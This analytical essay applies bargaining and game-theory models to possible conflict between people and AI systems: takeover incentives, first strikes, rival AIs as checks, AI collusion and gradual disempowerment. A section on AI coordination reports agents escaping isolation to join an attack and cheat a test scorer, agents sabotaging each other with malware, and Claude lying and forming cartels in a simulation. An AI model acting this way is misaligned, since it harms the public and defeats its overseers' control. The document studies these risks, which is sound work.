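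Even well-paid work might not protect what people own. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* observes that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. Similarly, an AI might consider whether $77 worth of sunlight would produce more of what it wanted if it went to people or to the AI's own machines. Hume's imagined creatures could likewise be useful to humans and still have no way to keep their possessions. Being useful gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold their work and the AI would be worse off without it.

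### A deal that both sides prefer to war

Political scientists have a standard way to work out what a threatened party can keep. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight, given that war destroys things that either side could have used. The states could instead agree in advance to the division that war would probably produce and avoid the losses of fighting.

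Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies this bargaining model to people and AI systems whose goals conflict. In the version that Fearon uses, the two sides are dividing something worth 1 in total. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war, a what the war would cost the AI and h what it would cost people. The winner takes everything, so war is worth p − a to the AI and 1 − p − h to people. Both prefer peace if the AI's share is

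more than p − a and less than p + h

If the AI had a 0.8 chance of winning a war and each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting, war would be worth 0.7 to the AI and 0.1 to people. Both would therefore do better with any division that gives the AI between 0.7 and 0.9. People could hope to keep between 0.1 and 0.3 without a war, even though they would probably lose one.

If the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.99 and its cost of war falls to 0.01, war is worth 0.98 to it, so people can secure at most 0.02. Half of that comes from their remaining chance of winning and half from the damage they would do to the AI in the war.

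Adding physical dependence on humans to the model changes the result considerably. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would lose their work if it fought them, and this loss counts against going to war.

| Situation | AI's chance of winning | Cost to AI | Cost to people | Most that people can secure | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate advantage | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
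| Overwhelming advantage | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Overwhelming advantage, but the AI needs human work | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Moderate advantage, but people need the AI | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 |

An AI that was almost certain to win but needed human work would accept a deal that left people with 0.31, slightly more than they could get from a weaker AI that didn't need them. Better planning can raise the AI's chance of winning without reducing its losses from a war. But when people depend on the AI, they would lose more in a war and so would accept less to avoid one. The model doesn't predict where in the range of acceptable deals the outcome will fall, so a skilled negotiator could hold people close to the least they would accept.

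Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with conflicting goals, strategic reasoning and roughly human-level power. He thinks the model doesn't apply to an AI dramatically stronger than people, just as it doesn't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the difference in power grows. This is close to the claim that a capability gap turns people into mere environment. His reasoning holds if the stronger side also doesn't need the weaker one. The AI in the third row of the table does need people, so it still has something to bargain over.

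### Why bargaining might fail

The AI and humans may miss a deal that both prefer to war because they disagree about who would win. If the AI correctly thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 but people think it is only 0.3, and each side expects to lose 0.1 by fighting, the AI will demand at least 0.7 of what is at stake and people will demand at least 0.6, which adds up to more than the whole.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AI. Tests of an AI's abilities don't translate into odds of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and people may assume that machines will always obey. Even an AI that could predict the outcome perfectly would have to convince people that its forecast was right. They would have good reason to doubt it, since an AI could gain a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

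An advantage to whoever strikes first can also make peace unstable. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. In the bargaining model, suppose each side loses 0.1 of the total at stake by fighting, and the AI's chance of winning is 0.9 if it attacks first but only 0.6 if people do. The AI then needs at least 0.8 of the total to refrain from attacking, and people need at least 0.3. No division can satisfy both because these shares add up to 1.1.

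Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law puts people in a prisoner's dilemma with AIs that have their own goals. In their model, each side can attack or ignore the other. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would do better if neither did.

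Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some basic legal rights that companies already have, such as the rights to make contracts and own property. Humans and AIs could then gain from trade over a long period, and would lose those gains by fighting. In the model, if attacking a peaceful partner brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein recognise that this incentive depends on whether people can go on producing something worth buying, so the proposal's success depends partly on how the dispute over comparative advantage is resolved. It also requires courts that an AI can't safely ignore.

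### A capability gap that is still growing

The bargaining model so far assumes that each side's strength stays the same. If the AI is growing stronger, people must consider whether it will keep to today's deal once it no longer has to. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is and neither wants to fight.

Suppose there are eleven equal periods and the two sides divide something worth 1 in each. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and a war costs each side 0.1, once. People have an even chance of winning if they fight now but only a 0.1 chance from the next period onwards. Fearon's own model runs forever and gives less weight to later periods, but the reasoning is the same:

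1. If people fight now, they can expect half of eleven periods, less the cost of the war. That is 5.5 − 0.1 = 5.4.
2. If they keep the peace, the most the AI can give them now is the whole of the first period, which is worth 1.
3. In the second period, ten periods remain. A threat to fight is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the AI has no reason to leave them more than that over the rest of the game.
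4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to people, and they do better by fighting.

Both sides would do better under a peace that gave people half of what is at stake in every period, which would be worth 5.5 to each side, compared with 5.4 from war. The AI might sincerely promise this split, but from the second period onwards it could demand nearly everything, and people would have to accept. As Fearon puts it, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack.

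In the example, people do better by fighting whenever their later chance of winning will fall below 0.45, so it doesn't have to fall as far as 0.1. They would hold back if war did them enough harm, but with a later chance of 0.1 that harm would have to exceed 4.5, which is over four periods' worth of everything the two sides have. Goldstein notes that the stronger side may also see an attack coming and strike first.

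A growing capability gap can thus make conflict more likely before it frees the AI from having to consider how humans will respond. People may have their best reason to try to stop the AI while it is still weak enough to be stopped, so a bid for power can expose it to a first strike. The claim that people become mere environment describes the end of this process and leaves out the dangerous period before it. However, the example treats humanity as a single player that sees the change coming. Real governments might not notice it, might disagree, or might each leave the fighting to others.

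Countries might also fight each other over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's model to argue that a state might attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence, because it could not trust the rival's promises about using the superintelligence.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts underlie several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately. Suppose that people's chance of winning in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in ten equal steps instead of one. Fighting at once is still worth 5.4, but waiting one period now reduces the value of their threat only to 4.5. The AI can therefore keep them at peace by giving them 0.9 of the first period. It can offer smaller and smaller shares in later periods, until it gives them nothing in the last. People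 never gain by fighting, though they end up just as weak as after a single fall.

Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities partly for this reason. He worries that progress could come in sudden jumps, either because new abilities appear unexpectedly as models grow or because AIs start improving themselves. In the model, a slower pace would make peace easier to keep, but people would still lose nearly all their bargaining power unless they used the extra time to protect it.

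Powell also describes how fighting can make sense without a shift in power, because guarding against an opponent forever can take more resources than trying to defeat it once. If people's chance of winning stayed at 0.5 but they had to spend 0.2 in every period to keep the AI in check, they would spend 2.2 over the eleven periods. The AI would accept no less than 5.4, so peace would leave people with at most 3.4 after that spending, and they would again do better by fighting.

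The stronger side can sometimes prevent a war by giving up part of its future strength. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain from transferring away the sources of its new power, because its rival then has less to fear. An AI could do something similar by leaving electricity and chip production under human control. If that kept people's later chance of winning at 0.45 or more, they would have no reason to attack in the first period of the example. The AI's continued dependence on people would make its promises easier to believe, whatever its intentions.

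Such an arrangement would be hard to negotiate because its terms would change the balance of power. In Goldstein's examples, an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and so do people who grant AIs even a limited right to improve themselves. He compares this to the Golan Heights, where whichever country held the high ground would gain a military advantage over the other.

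People may give up this protection without any negotiation. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to race to automate because automation will make production faster and cheaper. Each company would gain from replacing its own workers, even though everyone would share the resulting loss of control. AI could therefore become self-sufficient through many ordinary business decisions, none of which would look like a bid for power.

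## Whether rival AI systems restore strategic limits

An AI that could outmanoeuvre people and no longer needed their labour might still be constrained by other AIs. It could be far more capable than humans and still have a peer AI close behind it. If it does, the argument for treating its environment as fixed fails again, because the peer can learn as fast as the first AI, forecast its moves, and change its own policy while the first AI is still exploiting the old one.

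A peer AI might also succeed where people would be too slow. It could search networks for hidden copies of the first AI, warn people about a deception they had missed, or attack the data centres the first AI runs on.

In the earlier example, an AI gets 0.6 by holding back, 1 by seizing power unopposed and 0 by trying to seize it and being opposed. Suppose people can't oppose it, but each of several peers has a 20% chance of stopping it, independently of the others. Seizing power is then worth 0.8 with one peer, 0.64 with two and 0.51 with three. Three peers are therefore enough to make the AI hold back, even though any one of them would probably fail to stop it. But if the three are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they succeed or fail together, and seizing power is worth 0.8 again.

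Peers can also give an AI a new reason to seize power. An AI beyond human reach would not have Hobbes's motive of attacking first for safety, but an AI with peers might. If it gets nothing when a peer seizes power first, holding back is worth 0.6 only if all the peers hold back too. With three peers, a 15% chance that one of them won't hold back is enough to make seizing power the better choice.

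### How close the leading systems are

Epoch AI compares language models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held first place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

A company's lead can last longer than this suggests. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and some changes happened when a company overtook one of its own models. Of the five longest leads after GPT-4's, three ended when OpenAI overtook its own model. For example, GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 after 61 days.

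By autumn 2026, three companies were close to the front. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

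Other measures sometimes put other companies first. Claude Fable 5.2 also led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But on Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led a third ranking, based on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and finance (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

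Which AI is ahead can also vary by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. An AI that is ahead overall could therefore face a rival that is better at attacking or defending computers.

Open-weight models add more potential rivals. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. According to Epoch AI, the best of these models have trailed the best closed models since January 2026 by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay at six to seven months in October. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found a delay of four to seven months for a model released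 in June, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal tests.

A rival AI that is months behind can still do damage, in part because a system's repairs can reveal its weaknesses. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome, and an AI that expected an attack would be a harder target than an ordinary browser.

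Skill rankings leave out what each system controls. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. A model with fewer chips can run fewer copies, even if each copy is as capable as its rival. Public rankings also omit unreleased models, so a company's real lead could be larger than outsiders know.

The leading systems are close to each other in capability, but none has reached the lead over humans that the argument assumes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

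### What self-improvement could do to a lead

The order could change quickly if AI systems took over much of the work of improving themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend and that AI contributions to research could speed up progress, but caution that this score is a single data point.

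Faster progress might not separate the leader from everyone else. A lead of 8 points, or four months, implies progress of about 2 points a month. The table shows what could happen if progress became ten times faster.

| Scenario | Lead in time | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of 2026 | 4 months | 8 |
| Both speed up, and the follower also catches up ten times sooner | 12 days | 8 |
| Both speed up, but the follower stays four months behind | 4 months | 80 |
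| Only the leader speeds up, for two months | 22 months at the follower's pace | 44 |

Which of these is most realistic depends partly on how easily followers can learn from the leader. They can read its published research, hire its staff, or train their own models on its models' outputs (distillation). OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation. A company whose AI did most of its research could also publish less, employ fewer people who might leave, and keep its best model to itself.

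On the other hand, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader will slow down and followers will have a chance to catch up. A rival with as many chips could also run as many automated researchers. It's unclear how much strategic advantage even an 80-point lead would bring, because the index measures benchmark performance.

If the capability gap between rival AIs changed quickly, they could also face Fearon's commitment problem, because a trailing AI that expected to become helpless within weeks would have a reason to attack first.

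### A three-way duel

A peer AI can restrain another AI without protecting people, as a three-way duel shows. The best shooter hits 90% of the time, the second best 80%, and the weakest 50%. All three fire once, at the same moment, and one hit is fatal.

If each shooter aims at its strongest rival, the best shooter aims at the second best, and the other two aim at the best. The best survives only if both miss, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The second best also has a 10% chance of surviving, because it dies unless the best shooter misses. The weakest always survives because nobody shoots at it, and it has an 81% chance of being the only one left.

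The two best shots can do much better by agreeing to shoot at the weakest player, whose chance of surviving is then only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the weakest player still aims at the best shot, the best shot's chance of surviving rises to 0.5, and the second best is certain to survive.

| What happens | Best shot survives | Second best survives | Weakest survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shoots at its strongest rival | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
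| The two best agree to shoot the weakest | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| They agree, but the best shoots the second best | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| They agree, but the second best shoots the best | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The last two rows show why the agreement might fail. A player who breaks it is no less likely to survive this round and has a good chance of removing its main rival. If both break it, they are back in the situation in the first row. The two best shots need a way to trust each other, or to punish betrayal later. An AI that wanted only to survive might keep the agreement, but one that wanted to rule alone would be tempted to break it.

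If the weakest player stands for humanity, the first row is reassuring only if AIs can fight each other without hurting people. If each shot between the two strongest also had a 0.3 chance of accidentally killing the weakest, the weakest would survive only 49% of the time. AIs fighting over power stations and computer networks that people also use could do this kind of damage.

The weakest player's safety in the first row also doesn't depend on how well it shoots. It would be certain to survive even if it could never hit anything, because its rivals are shooting at each other. Once one of them had won, the winner would no longer have this reason to ignore the weakest player.

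### Evidence on coordination between AI systems

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research.

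OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack, mainly to learn how to cheat the test's automatic scorer. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

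This is worrying evidence about control, but weak evidence that rival AIs would unite against people. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the main model was an internal OpenAI model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the agents were therefore copies of one model, and both models came from the same company. The agents also faced a similar obstacle and had the same goal, a passing score. AIs that came from rival developers and had conflicting goals would have much more to disagree about.

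Anderson (2026) gives further reasons for caution in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. An agent was unlikely to discover the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so those that joined may have been unusually willing to do so. OpenAI had disabled its monitoring systems for the test and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more ready to defer to others. In separate tests, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories, but this too was cooperation between copies.

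Copies of one model can also fight each other when their instructions conflict. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude agents to convert the same software into different programming languages. The agents tried to stop each other and shut each other down, and some escalated to malware that copied itself. The experiment supports the idea that AIs with different goals would resist each other, but also suggests that this resistance might be destructive.

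Competitors sometimes cooperate at someone else's expense. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents. A cartel resembles the agreement between the two best shots, since its members stop competing with each other so they can take more from their customers. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the relevant training out of Claude Opus 4.8, so competition between AIs does not inevitably produce it.

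Anthropic has also studied teams of AIs that work together openly. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared single agents with teams on ten consultancy tasks and two software tasks that each set a business goal against an ethical one. In all 12 tasks, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one.

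In one consultancy task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. A team of agents using the same model proposed finding customers in poor areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

Some of these failures came from dividing up the work. Agents with narrow jobs didn't consider the overall purpose, and in the software teams no agent kept track of the ethical goal. The difference between teams and single agents was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, so developers may be able to reduce the problem. These teams shared a goal, so the results are again little evidence about rivals, but they show that testing each AI separately is not enough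 to establish how a group will behave.

For AIs to guard each other, they must report misconduct and someone must act on the reports. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the July attack. In Shen and colleagues' teams, some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. An AI willing to object might therefore be of little use unless it can reach a person with the power to intervene.

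A monitor also works better if it differs from the system it monitors. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they are copies with the same weaknesses. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from different model families.

### Whether a balance of power would protect people

Several strong AIs might settle into a balance of power, in which each holds back because the others would resist. Tarsney's argument about multipolar worlds supports this hope, since power is less attractive when no agent can get close to holding all of it. The kind of adaptation Trivedi and colleagues describe would also happen much faster if AIs were the ones adapting.

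People might benefit from rules that AIs adopted for dealing with one another. AIs that wanted to trade would need contracts and secure property. If one AI seized people's property, the others would learn that it broke agreements with the weak, and any of them might become weak one day. They would therefore have a reason to defend people's property even if they cared nothing for people.

This argument holds only if AIs see an attack on people as a threat to themselves. They might instead adopt rules that protect only AIs. Prussia, Russia and Austria similarly preserved the balance of power among themselves by dividing up Poland in three stages between 1772 and 1795. Rivalry can also help a weaker country. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it had to give up territory to both.

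People could have more influence if two AIs were almost equally strong. Suppose one AI has 46% of the total power, another has 44% and people have 10%, and any side with more than half can win. Each AI then needs people's help to defeat the other, although people are much weaker than either. If the leading AI's share suddenly rises to 55%, it no longer needs people, and the other AI can't win even with their help, so people could lose their bargaining position.

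A more pessimistic view is that AIs would have better reasons to cooperate with each other than with people. They could communicate faster, and they might find each other's commitments easier to verify. If two AIs each controlled 40% of the world's resources and people controlled the remaining 20%, the AIs could split people's share and each gain another 10% of the total.

The AIs would have to trust each other afterwards. If dispossessing people created a risk of war between them, and each AI would lose 30% of all resources in such a war, the gain would be worthwhile only if that risk was below one in three. AIs that could verify each other's promises might reduce the risk well below that. AIs with similar goals might also find it easier to agree on how to use what they took. Conflicting goals and private plans would make collusion harder, but they would also make war between the AIs more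 likely.

Developers could improve people's chances by giving at least some AIs a reliable concern for human welfare. Those AIs would have a reason to protect people regardless of the balance of power. But this would require developers to shape the AIs' goals successfully, and competition between AIs can't guarantee that they will.

### Displacement without an attack

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also by being needed. If AI takes over their work, people could lose both kinds of influence.

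In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Most people depend on their earnings to buy things, and their spending gives businesses a reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break this link if AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers. A company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to one that let its AI make decisions. People who expected automation would also have less reason to train for the jobs it threatened, so companies would come to depend on AI even sooner.

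The effects could spread from the economy to politics. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to listen to them. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to reverse the change.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain comfortable, perhaps living on investments or government payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy grows.

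Peer AIs would not necessarily prevent humans from being displaced, and competition between them could speed it up. An AI that replaced a few accountants or delivery drivers would not be attacking anyone and would give nobody a reason to retaliate. Like a firm in Gauthier's competitive market, each AI in a crowded economy could be too small to provoke a response, even if all of them together pushed people aside.

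The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a similar future, which he calls a production web. Automated companies trade mainly with one another, and eventually they can mine materials, build factories and produce electricity without human help. Their boards want them to benefit people, but regular consultation slows them down, so each board gives its AI more freedom to keep up with competitors. The companies end up using resources that people need to survive.

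Critics of this scenario ask why an AI that was faithful to its company's owners would let that happen. It could make as much money as its rivals and spend it on what the owners wanted. It could also warn the owners about the danger and help them negotiate with other companies. Critch replies that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An AI might follow its board's instruction to move faster while making many small decisions the board would have disliked. The companies might also fail to agree on a slower pace even though they would all prefer it.

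Competition might leave a good deal of room for human interests if protecting them slows growth only slightly, but very little if it slows growth a lot. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some of its resources on people's welfare and grows more slowly. If the second grows by 9% a year, it will still have 39% of their combined size after 50 years. If it grows by 5% a year, it will have only 9%.

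The argument for gradual disempowerment rests more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence that it has begun. Earlier technologies replaced many kinds of work without reducing labour's share of the American economy for long. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could eventually do nearly all cognitive work, which no earlier technology could. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough. A gradual change would at least give people time to act. But a company or country that slowed down alone could fall behind, so slowing down would probably require an agreement that competitors also had to keep.
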